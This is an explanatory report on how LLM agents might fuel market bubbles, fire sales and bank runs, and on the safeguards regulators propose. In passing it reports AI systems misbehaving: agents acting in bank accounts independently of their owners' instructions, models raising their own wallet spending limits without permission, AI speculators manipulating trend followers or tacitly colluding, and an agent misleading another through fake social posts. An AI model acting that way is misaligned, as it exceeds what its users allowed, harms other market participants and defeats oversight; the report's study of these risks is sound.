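Both teams' LLMs made smaller pricing errors than people did. But the same two models' errors were about six times as large in Ouyang and Sui's market as in Henning and colleagues', even though the rules were almost the same and Ouyang and Sui's prompt stated that the share was worth 14. The two experiments used different prompts and numbers of rounds. Versions of the same model can also behave very differently. Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest bubbles in the study, while Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost perfectly.

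Mixing models did not always prevent bubbles. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble, with a lower peak than in typical human markets. The accurate model reduced the other model's bubble in some of Ouyang and Sui's mixed markets, but in others the price errors were about as large as the worse model's.

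Ouyang and Sui also changed the prompts for every agent in a market at once. They do not clearly state the units of these results, which appear to be average prices.

| Behaviour | Average price when the prompt encouraged it | Average price when the prompt discouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the prompt | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Believing that old values no longer apply | 22.5 | 14.9 |
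| Herding | 17.1 | 16.5 |

Encouraging agents to follow trends raised the overpricing from 3 to more than 8, and discouraging it roughly halved the overpricing. Prompts about herding made no significant difference. This fits Hansen and Lee's finding that LLMs give little weight to other people's trades, though an agent that ignores other traders may still buy because the price has risen.

Prompts can also make copies of one model trade in opposite directions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2024) built a market with a full order book and assigned the agents strategies in their prompts. Agents told to invest by value bought when the price was below the share's value and sold when it was above. Agents told to follow momentum responded more to recent price changes. Both types followed their instructions even when they lost money.

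Agents that share a model may still trade differently if their users give them different instructions. Lopez-Lira warns that many agents with similar prompts or models could respond to a shock together. A popular prompt template that tells agents to sell into a falling market could be more dangerous than a popular model, because an agent that follows its instructions would keep selling when a human trader might hesitate. This is hard to judge from most simulations because they give every agent nearly the same prompt, while real companies' prompts could be more varied or copied from a few vendors.

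### AI speculators that exploit trend followers

Some AI traders might cause a crash on purpose, or at least profit from one. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research associated with Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors". These investors buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall.

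In a hypothetical example, several speculators know that a share is worth $100. They buy until the price reaches $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them. The price then drops back towards $100, and the trend followers take the loss. The speculators can also do the reverse, selling first, waiting for the fall to trigger other investors' loss limits, and buying back at a lower price.

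This is not herding, because the speculators act on their own information instead of setting it aside to copy others, and they choose trades for the effect on other traders. The trend followers respond to a common signal, the price, which the speculators have distorted. Running the speculators on different models would not remove their incentive to distort it, since each profits from the same weakness. Trend followers could protect themselves by making their rules less predictable, and regulators could look for trades that make sense only as a way to provoke others.

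*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes that economists had already shown that rational speculators may amplify positive-feedback trading, and it derives a similar result for learning agents. Software may also be able to coordinate without an explicit agreement. Lopez-Lira cites earlier work by Dou and co-authors in which AI speculators learned by trial and error to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating.

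*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes an even more direct form of manipulation. A trading agent that controlled an LLM's posts on a simulated social network learned to mislead another agent that traded on sentiment, and raised its profit by about 50%. The survey also reports that no study it reviewed had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, so there is little real evidence to check the simulations against.

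### The central banks' own simulation

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulation with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare LLM asset managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less similar. The project's poster also describes tests of whether LLM agents amplify stress and of ways to change their behaviour.

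A direct comparison of this kind could help show whether the main danger comes from the models or the rules around them. Ross and colleagues studied LLMs without automatic risk rules, while Kohli's study included such rules but no LLMs. The project's page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report.

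## How much cash and trading AI agents control today

Kohli's simulated advisers managed up to 20% of the market, and agents held every deposit in Fu and colleagues' bank. Nobody publishes these shares for real markets or banks. The only evidence is one broker's count of accounts, some named products and a few remarks by officials. It suggests that LLM agents do little of today's trading, but almost nothing is known about how much cash they can move.

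### Trading accounts

In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This fits Breeden's description of trading firms as mostly giving autonomous AI lower-risk tasks such as research. Barr was referring to LLMs and similar models. Fixed-rule algorithms already did much of the trading in some markets by 2010.

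Barr was more worried about the future. He said that if traders came to rely on the same few models, a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt the whole market.

Individual investors have adopted trading agents faster than Barr's statement might suggest. According to Wang and Saxena, the US online broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. They also name Composer, RockAlpha and Nof1.ai as services where agents already handle real money. The Robinhood figure does not cover how much money the accounts hold or how many trade without their owners' approval.

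If the 150,000 accounts held an average of $5,000 each, they would hold $750 million in total. Even if they sold everything at once, the sales would be less than a fifth the size of the $4.1 billion order that started the 2010 flash crash. To match that order, the accounts would need an average of about $27,000 each. To make up even 1% of the US stock market, they would need more than $3 million each.

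But the agents' holdings could be large compared with normal trading in a small company's shares. Suppose 2% of that $750 million, or $15 million, is in one company whose shares normally trade $3 million a day. If the agents all sold at once, they would be trying to sell five days' volume. Wang and Saxena also think a group of compromised agents would be most likely to do damage in shares with few buyers.

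The popularity of trading software is a poor measure of how much money agents control. The most widely used academic design for a trading agent has over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. But Wang and Saxena examined seven code releases from published designs, and none included code for sending orders to a market. A developer could add it, but many people who starred the project may only have read the code or tested it on past prices.

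In Alpha Arena, a public contest, six leading models traded crypto perpetual futures with real money and gave a reason, a confidence score and an exit plan for every trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that most lost money over the short season and that their confidence did not match their results. The contest shows that models can trade unattended, but six accounts are far too few to move a market.

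Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI agents on registered brokerages, including some about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". Brokers that offer special accounts for agents could answer some of these questions from their own records, but they would find it harder to identify customers who connect an agent to an ordinary account.

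### Company cash

Treasury software can forecast when a company will need cash, recommend a transfer for a person to approve, or make the transfer unattended. Vendors may call all three "agentic", but only unattended transfers could drain a bank's deposits in minutes.

Mukherjee (2026) writes in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* that Kyriba, Trovata, GTreasury, Agicap, SAP and Oracle "could" build autonomous tools into corporate finance systems. These companies have many customers, but that is not evidence that agents already move those customers' cash. Meow does offer its customers full autonomy, which lets agents transfer money unattended. In JPMorgan's examples, a person still approved the AI system's proposals. There is no public count of the companies that let agents move money without that approval, or of the amount involved.

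Software that only recommends transfers could also contribute to a run. Suppose 300 treasurers use the same software, and at 9:00 it advises each of them to withdraw $10 million from the same bank. If the treasurers all approve their transfers within an hour, the bank loses $3 billion by 10:00. The bank would have an hour to respond, instead of the few minutes it would have if the transfers were automatic, and some treasurers might phone it before approving.

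Average adoption across all companies would be a poor measure of this risk. In the earlier example of a bank with $5 billion in cash, agents would need to control about 31% of its uninsured deposits to exhaust the cash on their own. Few banks are likely to be near that level today. But ten accounts at SVB held $13.3 billion, so at a bank with a few very large depositors, it could be enough for a handful of them to adopt agents. A bank for technology start-ups would probably reach that level long before a typical bank, because its customers tend to adopt new software early.

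The newsletter Fintech Takes describes a hypothetical run like Silicon Valley Bank's in which companies' AI agents all withdraw deposits in response to the bank's press release, without venture capital firms urging companies to leave. That would require the depositors who hold most of the bank's uninsured money to let agents transfer it without human approval. No published figures show whether this is true of any bank.

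The outcome may also depend on who supplies the agents. Mukherjee argues that banks can keep their corporate deposits if they provide the agents themselves, and may lose them if software vendors do. A vendor that controls many companies' agents could redirect all their cash by changing one rule. A bank has little reason to build an agent that withdraws deposits from that bank, so a treasurer might not trust the bank's agent to judge when to withdraw.

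### Agents inside household accounts

Banks have better evidence of agents in household accounts, though not of how much money those agents move. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, says major US banks have detected unvetted third-party agents operating inside customers' accounts, though her sources are mostly unnamed. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks prohibit. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) describes the same practice.

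In other cases, agents phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

Barr said in his November speech that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the bank could not verify that the customer had authorised them, or that their actions matched the customer's instructions. This does not prove theft, because an agent using its owner's password with permission would look much the same. Barr gave no count of affected accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026).

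Barr also warned that agents could detect a difference in yields or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically. A run could then play out in minutes, according to the summary of his speech in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026). Barr proposed safeguards such as checking the customer's consent to each type of action. He was describing a possible future, and nobody has reported such a run.

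The largest US banks restricted AI agents' access between 2 and 21 October, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would limit agents' access because "you don't want rogue agents". Citigroup and Bank of America also restricted agents. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, so an agent can see a balance but not move money.

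Read-only access makes a run within minutes less likely, but an agent could still warn its owner that a bank is in trouble, and the owner could withdraw by phone within the hour. The restrictions also work only if the bank can recognise an agent that logs in with a customer's own password. Pape reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (June 2026) that two industry leaders thought banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. If the restrictions lead agents to imitate human customers more closely, banks will find the agents even harder to count.

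### The argument over idle deposits

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can make payments for consumers through a digital wallet. It soon overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the United States. According to International Business Times, shares of JPMorgan and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days because investors feared Muse would help customers find cheaper alternatives.

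Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, then considered how such assistants might affect household deposits in a research note, *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and Slok argued that agents could soon move this cash automatically into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%. A household with $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year in interest instead of $10.

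Slok's warning depends on the large assumption that every household uses an agent to get the best return on its cash. Banks could then lose much of the cheap deposits that fund their loans, he said, as the Chinese news site 金融界 reported in *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026).

Customers of three banks, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 3.3% on all of it would cost the banks about $53 billion a year. Mukherjee cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that agents put $65 billion of banks' net interest income at risk.

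Bank specialists doubted that AI agents would cause bank runs soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositor inertia. Moving a checking balance to another bank is harder than paying a shop through a wallet, because the agent needs access to the account and somewhere to send the money. Inertia is also a strong reason for doubt, because customers could already earn far more by opening another account themselves, and most have not. Vigna (2026) replied a day later, in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, that Slok might be premature, but "not that premature".

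The two sides disagree mainly about why people leave money in low-paying accounts. If people do so because comparing rates and moving money takes effort, agents remove most of that effort. If they want all their money at a familiar bank, or do not trust software with it, a better assistant will change their behavior less. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* argues that easier comparison and switching could affect deposits even before agents act autonomously. Curinos also cites reports that at least one large bank is testing an agent that moves customers' money to higher-paying options. If customers accept that product, inertia is probably weaker than Crosman's experts believe.

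### How a slow drain could prepare a run

Slok used the word "run", but he was describing a steady drain, in which customers leave for a better rate and may do so over months. Insured depositors have as much reason to move as anyone else, and a bank can slow the drain by paying more. In a run, depositors leave because they fear losing their money, so insured customers mostly stay and a higher rate does little to stop the others.

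A drain also does less harm to the banking system as a whole, because when a household moves money to a better-paying bank, one bank loses a deposit and another gains it. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, argues that most of the cash would stay in the banking system and that banks' profits would fall long before their deposits did.

The bank that loses the money can still become more vulnerable. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of uninsured company deposits and $8 billion of insured household deposits that pay 0.1%. It has $4 billion in cash, which earns 3.5%, and makes a profit of $200 million a year. Household agents then start moving $2 billion to other banks. The table shows three ways the bank could respond. The last column assumes that customers withdraw a quarter of all deposits over a ten-hour day, as they tried to do at SVB.

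| Bank's response | Cash | Annual profit | Time until cash runs out in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drain | $4 billion | $200 million | 8 hours |
| Pay the $2 billion out of cash | $2 billion | $132 million | About 4½ hours |
| Borrow $2 billion at 4% to replace it | $4 billion | $122 million | About 9 hours |
| Pay all households 3.3%, so that none leave | $4 billion | Loss of $56 million | 8 hours |

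If the bank pays out of cash, the uninsured share of its deposits rises from 60% to 67%, because the customers who left were the ones most likely to stay in a run. If it borrows, it usually has to pledge collateral, which it could not pledge again in an emergency. The banks that survived the runs of March 2023 did so largely by borrowing. If it raises its rate, it keeps the deposits but makes a loss instead of a profit, and treasury agents that read its next accounts might leave because of that loss.

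Agents that chase higher yields could also make a later run faster, because they would already have an account at a second bank and standing permission to move money there. The banks that attract this money would also risk losing it, because an agent that deposited it for an extra half a percentage point of interest might move it again for the same reason.

Agents could also reduce the risk. An agent managing $1 million could put $250,000 in each of four banks, so that deposit insurance covered all of it. Its owner would then have little reason to join a run. This would not work well for a company with $500 million in cash, which would need 2,000 banks.

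### What nobody has measured

Even with good figures for how much agents control, regulators would need to know whether they act alike. Economists have a standard measure for this, named after Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who used it in 1992 to study US pension funds. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applies it to live trading by agents. For each asset and period, the measure is

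H = |b − B| − C,

where b is the share of the agents trading that asset who bought it, B is the share of buyers across all assets in the same period, and C is the average gap between b and B that chance alone would produce. If agents decide independently, H averages zero.

Suppose half of all the agents' trades on a given day are purchases, but of the 100 agents trading one particular share, 70 buy it and 30 sell it. The gap is 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points, and subtracting that leaves an H of about 16. The pension funds in the 1992 study averaged 2.7. With only six agents, as in Alpha Arena, chance produces an average gap of about 16 points, so researchers would need many trades to detect herding.

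The measure has a serious weakness for studying fire sales. If 90% of agents sell every asset on the same day, b and B both fall to 10%, and H is about zero. Comparing b with its usual level on calm days, instead of with B, would avoid this. If that level were 50%, H would be about 36. The measure also ignores trade size, so an agent selling $10 million counts the same as one selling $100.

H, usually called the "herding measure", does not show whether agents copied each other or responded to the same signal. A researcher would also need the agents' inputs and model versions to distinguish the two.

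The basic calculation needs only a list of the accounts that agents control and the time and direction of each trade. Pension fund studies could use quarterly records, but agents can react within seconds, so minutes would be a better interval. Brokers have the trading records, while AI vendors are more likely to know the model version and inputs, so no single firm has all the data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also mentions the correlation between agents' positions, which could help detect a build-up of similar holdings before it leads to forced selling like that of August 2007.

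A similar measure for deposits would compare how many agents moved money out of each bank in a given hour with how many moved money in. The Fedwire records that revealed the runs of 2023 would not be enough, because they do not show whether an agent ordered a payment. Many banks cannot yet tell either.

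## Circuit breakers, kill switches and other safeguards

Most of the rules that limit runs and fire sales are older than AI agents, and many apply to agents unchanged. A stock market halt, for example, stops every trader, human or AI. But almost all the automatic brakes apply to trading. US banks have no equivalent for withdrawals, so they rely on deposit insurance, borrowing and their own cash.

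### Brakes on trading

A *circuit breaker* is a preset rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. These two pauses do not apply after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's three levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

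Individual shares have narrower limits. Exchanges prevent trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC approved these bands after the 2010 flash crash.

Pausing trading in one share can disrupt the pricing of funds that own it. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, according to SEC staff. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep its price close to the basket's value. That morning many arbitrageurs could not value the baskets or hedge their trades, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

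Other controls apply to individual firms. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a customer's preset credit limit or look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a customer's trading agent cannot switch them off.

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lacked good checks on its automated trading, and faulty software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under its market access rule.

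A *kill switch* stops a particular system or firm from sending further orders. EU rules in force since 2018 require every investment firm that uses algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on all exchanges at once. The firm's monitoring system must also produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. The EU definition of algorithmic trading covers any trading in which a computer sets the details of orders with little or no human involvement, so it should include most trading agents.

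These controls work well against one faulty system but less well against many that work as intended. Suppose 300 funds use the same trading agent, and each fund's broker lets the fund sell up to $20 million of shares. If all the funds sell the full amount at once, every order passes its broker's check, but the total is $6 billion, more than the $4.1 billion order that started the 2010 crash.

### Gates and fees

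Deposit insurance and central bank lending make it safer to keep money in a bank, and liquidity rules require the bank to hold cash to pay depositors who withdraw anyway. The remaining option is to make withdrawals harder or more expensive.

In theory, a limit on withdrawals can prevent a run without ever being triggered. Diamond and Dybvig considered a bank that stops paying once it has served the number of depositors it expects to need cash, which is 20 for the example bank. The other 80 know that the bank will never have to sell loans at a loss, so they expect to get $1.10 each and have no reason to run. But the bank has to know the right number in advance, because if 30 people have bills to pay, ten of them will find the bank closed.

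A fee can have the same effect without closing the bank or fund. In the fund that Anand and colleagues studied, each $1 redemption cost the fund $1.25 of assets, so the other investors lost 25 cents. Suppose the fund charges a fee of 20 cents and pays out 80 cents. It then needs to sell exactly $1 of assets, which is one investor's share of the fund. If W of the 50 investors redeem, each one who stays receives

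2θ × (50 − W)/(50 − W) = 2θ.

With the fee, an investor's payoff no longer depends on how many others redeem. At θ = 0.55, staying pays $1.10 and redeeming pays $0.80, whereas without the fee, 14 redemptions were enough to make staying worse than redeeming. An LLM agent that reasons about other investors would therefore have no reason to redeem just because it expected them to. However, the fund has to estimate its selling costs correctly, which is hard in a crisis. If it had to sell $1.50 of assets for every dollar raised, the same fee would leave the investors who stay with part of the loss.

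### The halts of 2016 and 2020

The US market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of 7% halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Shares continued to fall after some of the halts but never reached the 13% level. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, and the SEC made the rule permanent the next year. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, and the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures during those two weeks.

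China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers. On 4 January 2016, its first trading day with a market-wide breaker, the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, which triggered a 15-minute halt. Within about seven minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7%, which ended trading for the day. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

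China's securities regulator said the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which traders sell faster because a halt is close. The two levels were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. But bad economic news and a weaker currency were already pushing prices down. The index also kept falling after the breaker was suspended and lost about a fifth of its value over the month, so the breaker can explain only part of the selling.

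*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains how a magnet effect can arise among rational traders. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Suppose an optimist has $100 of her own money, borrows $50 and holds $150 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell shares as prices fall and repay the loan. Once it closes, she still owes the money but can't sell, even if her shares lose value, so she sells $50 of them before the halt. All the optimists do the same, and the price has to fall until pessimists will buy.

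In the model, the breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the limit, and raises the chance of reaching it. Traders sell early because they know the rule and can see how close the halt is, not because they panic or copy one another. In the basic version, a halt lasts until the end of the trading period, so it resembles China's 7% rule more than a 15-minute pause.

### Why money fund gates backfired

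From 2016, US prime money market funds, which lend to banks and companies, could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days (a *redemption gate*) and charge withdrawal fees of up to 2%. They could do so when their *weekly liquid assets*, those they could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of total assets. Regulators hoped these powers would stop runs.

In March 2020, prime money market funds for institutions lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks. Under the rules at the time, a fund could temporarily suspend withdrawals, or "impose a gate", if its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that investors withdrew more from funds that were closer to that threshold. No fund imposed a gate, and withdrawals slowed after the Federal Reserve created an emergency facility to support the funds.

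Funds with little cash were also the riskiest, so investors might have left some of them even without a gate rule. Even so, the SEC decided that linking gates and fees to a published number had encouraged early withdrawals. In 2023 it removed the funds' power to impose temporary gates and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. It also introduced a mandatory fee for institutional prime funds when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless selling costs are negligible.

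Diamond and Dybvig's limit on withdrawals prevents runs, while the money funds' gates seem to have encouraged them, because the two had different investors. In the model, depositors who don't need cash early can wait until the loans mature. A company with money in a prime fund may be healthy and patient but still have to pay its staff on Friday, so a gate is dangerous for it even if the fund is certain to repay everything later.

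### Would agents race to beat a brake?

An LLM has probably read the rules for trading halts in its training data, and any agent can look them up. Whether it would rush to sell before a halt depends largely on how long the halt would keep it from trading. At the volatility of mid-March 2020, about 80% a year, share prices typically move about 1% in 15 minutes of trading and 5% in a full day. A trader who expects a 15-minute pause therefore has a much weaker reason to sell first than one who expects to be unable to trade until the next day. This may be why the US halts worked better than China's.

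With the old fund gates, an agent could work out exactly when the danger began. Suppose a fund has $1 billion, including $400 million of weekly liquid assets, and pays withdrawals from those. If investors withdraw x million dollars, the gate becomes possible when

(400 − x)/(1,000 − x) = 0.3,

which gives x = 143. An agent would want its money out before the first 14.3% of the fund had left, and would expect other agents to make the same calculation. The LLMs in *Ex Machina* handled a similar break-even problem almost perfectly, so this one should not be difficult for newer models.

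None of the withdrawal experiments tested whether agents would rush to withdraw before a gate was imposed. Q-learning agents would not read the rule and would respond only after gates had trapped them in training. If the hot stove effect applied, a few bad experiences could make them avoid funds with gates permanently. Anand and colleagues concluded that the risk to financial stability depends on how an AI system works, and its response to a gate probably does too.

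Better-designed safeguards can make it harder to gain by getting out first. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, everyone who redeems on a day when the mandatory fee applies pays it, so redeeming earlier that day brings no advantage. Agents that expect a fee tomorrow may redeem today, but if enough of them do, they trigger the fee today. The five-second pause that stopped the 2010 crash was hard to anticipate because it depended on orders waiting in the market as well as a published price level.

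### What officials propose

Regulators agree that agents could speed up a crisis, but few have proposed a rule aimed at herding. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She raised this as a question for research, along with whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

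A market-wide kill switch for one model would be risky because it would stop the model's purchases as well as its sales. Suppose traders want to sell 100 contracts and buy 70, and copies of a faulty model account for 60 of the sales and 20 of the purchases. Switching the copies off leaves 40 sales and 50 purchases, and the price can recover. If the copies instead account for 30 sales and 40 purchases, switching them off leaves 70 sales and 30 purchases, and the crash gets worse. Authorities would need to know whether the agents were net buyers or net sellers, and nobody currently collects that information.

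The Bank had already told Parliament about its research in April 2026, after the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Breeden disagreed in a reply to the committee and said the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, including tests for herding that could worsen a sell-off. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said the same month that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but that the risks could rise rapidly.

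At the conference where Breeden spoke, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that fast automated trading could spread from shares and government bonds to assets that are harder to sell (Adrian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well for these assets because many of them trade privately between dealers, not on an exchange. A bank facing a run usually raises cash by selling bonds and loans, and a halt on share trading would not slow those sales.

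In his November 2026 speech, Barr focused on customers' accounts. According to Charles, he called for strict authentication, "explicit consent verification for specific actions" and "technical controls limiting agent capabilities". Barr did not announce a rule requiring these measures. With such limits, a bank could let an agent pay bills but not send the whole balance to a new account.

His proposals are mainly meant to prevent unauthorised transfers, but they could also slow a run. In the earlier example, a bank with $5 billion in cash ran out in about three minutes when agents controlled half its uninsured deposits. If approvals spread the agents' withdrawals over two hours, the cash would last about 70 minutes. That might be long enough to arrange a loan, though not to find a buyer for the bank. The delay would disappear if companies approved in advance any withdrawal that followed a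 downgrade.

Breeden doubts that people could realistically approve everything agents do. She and Barr do not necessarily disagree, because a bank could ask for consent only above a certain amount and let software handle the rest. But an agent must not be able to change its own limits. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on Circle cryptocurrency wallets without human permission. The bank or broker should therefore enforce the limits, as Rule 15c3-5 already requires for trading.

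*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests stronger controls for digital wallets. It lists compulsory registration of wallets that agents control, caps on how much they can transfer, alerts for unusual activity, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. Registration would also help show how much money agents can move. Authorities could relax these controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. The suggestions are not Bank policy.

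The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation on AI in June 2026. It set out 12 "sound practices" for financial firms, covering board oversight, explainability, human oversight and outside suppliers (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). The FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards for AI, including agents (Reuters, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). The final version, published on 16 October, also has 12 practices (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). The practices are recommendations, so a firm that ignores them breaks no rule unless its national regulator adopts them.

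The FSB accepts that people cannot keep up with large numbers of agents, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says this shaped the FSB's recommendations on human oversight. An AI system checking another could catch more errors than a tired employee, but the two could make the same mistake if they rely on the same model.

JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that many practices for governing agents are still new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. It asked for minimum controls for outside AI suppliers, because a bank may not be able to evaluate an agent without information from its developer. A larger gap is that the FSB's practices are for financial firms, so they do not cover a treasury agent that works for a manufacturer. The manufacturer's bank can control what the agent does in the company's account, but not which model the agent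 uses or how it decides to move deposits elsewhere.

Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets financial regulators directly supervise and set rules for technology companies that the Treasury designates as essential to the financial system. Bruce reports that members of Parliament criticised the Treasury in April for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026. A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions that year but did not name the companies it was considering.

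### The case for existing rules

Some regulators think current rules are broad enough. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI because its existing framework already reduced many of the risks. That same year, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, though the proposal did not address herding.

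A good argument for this position is that existing rules hold a firm responsible for its orders whatever system produced them. A new rule for "AI agents" would also have to define the term, and firms might redesign or rename their systems to fall outside the definition. Traders also rarely use generative AI to trade autonomously, which is another reason to wait.

The argument that existing safeguards would contain a run is stronger for trading than for deposits. Brokers already have credit limits, exchanges can halt trading, and EU firms have kill switches, so an LLM trading agent would face several safeguards before it could do much damage. A treasury agent withdrawing its company's own money faces hardly any, because the withdrawal is not an error and breaks no limit, even if hundreds of other agents do the same in the same minute.

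Waiting also carries some risk because companies could adopt agents faster than regulators write rules for them. Breeden said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". After the March 2020 run on money funds, US regulators took more than three years to issue the final reform rule, and companies could give treasury agents much more authority over a similar period.

Some brokers have added controls without waiting for regulators. According to Pape, Robinhood's agentic accounts separate the money an agent can use from the rest, set limits and include a kill switch, but leave the risk with the customer. One of the industry leaders Pape quotes wants banks to send all agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. That would let a bank see how much money agents control and slow them all at once. It would also let the bank delay customers who have a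 good reason to leave.

### Which safeguard for which cause

A safeguard that works against one cause of a run may do nothing about another.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models and data | Mistaken responses to a common signal | Some users get a worse model | Research question |
| Different risk limits and staggered selling | Fire sales | Late sellers may get lower prices | Tested in simulation |
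| Order checks and kill switches | One faulty trading system | Can remove buyers too | Rule |
| Market-wide halts | Fast falls in share prices | Traders cannot sell or hedge | Rule |
| Brake on a faulty AI model | Many copies making the same error | Can remove buyers too | Research question |
| Consent checks and agent limits | Very fast withdrawals | Slows urgent payments | Proposal |
| Higher insurance for payroll accounts | Fear of other depositors | Higher premiums, less scrutiny of banks | Proposal |
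| Central bank lending | Fear of other depositors | Possible public losses | In use |
| Withdrawal fees | Fear of other fund investors | Penalises those who need cash | Rule for some US funds |
| Gates | Fear of other fund investors | Traps cash and may start a race | Removed for US money funds |

Using a wider variety of models reduces needless runs only if the alternatives are nearly as accurate. Suppose 100 treasury agents use one model that wrongly flags danger in 5% of news reports. The bank then faces a needless run on one report in 20. Suppose instead that the agents are divided equally among four models that make independent mistakes, and that the bank gets into trouble when more than 34 agents withdraw. One mistaken model moves only 25 agents, so at least two must be wrong about the same report. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, this happens on 3.4% of reports. If each is wrong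 10% of the time, it happens on 5.2%, slightly more often than with the single, more accurate model.

Real models also make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit further. A regulator would find it hard to tell companies to use a less accurate model to protect the financial system. Getting them to use different news sources and credit scores might be easier, and would also help prevent one false report from misleading every model.

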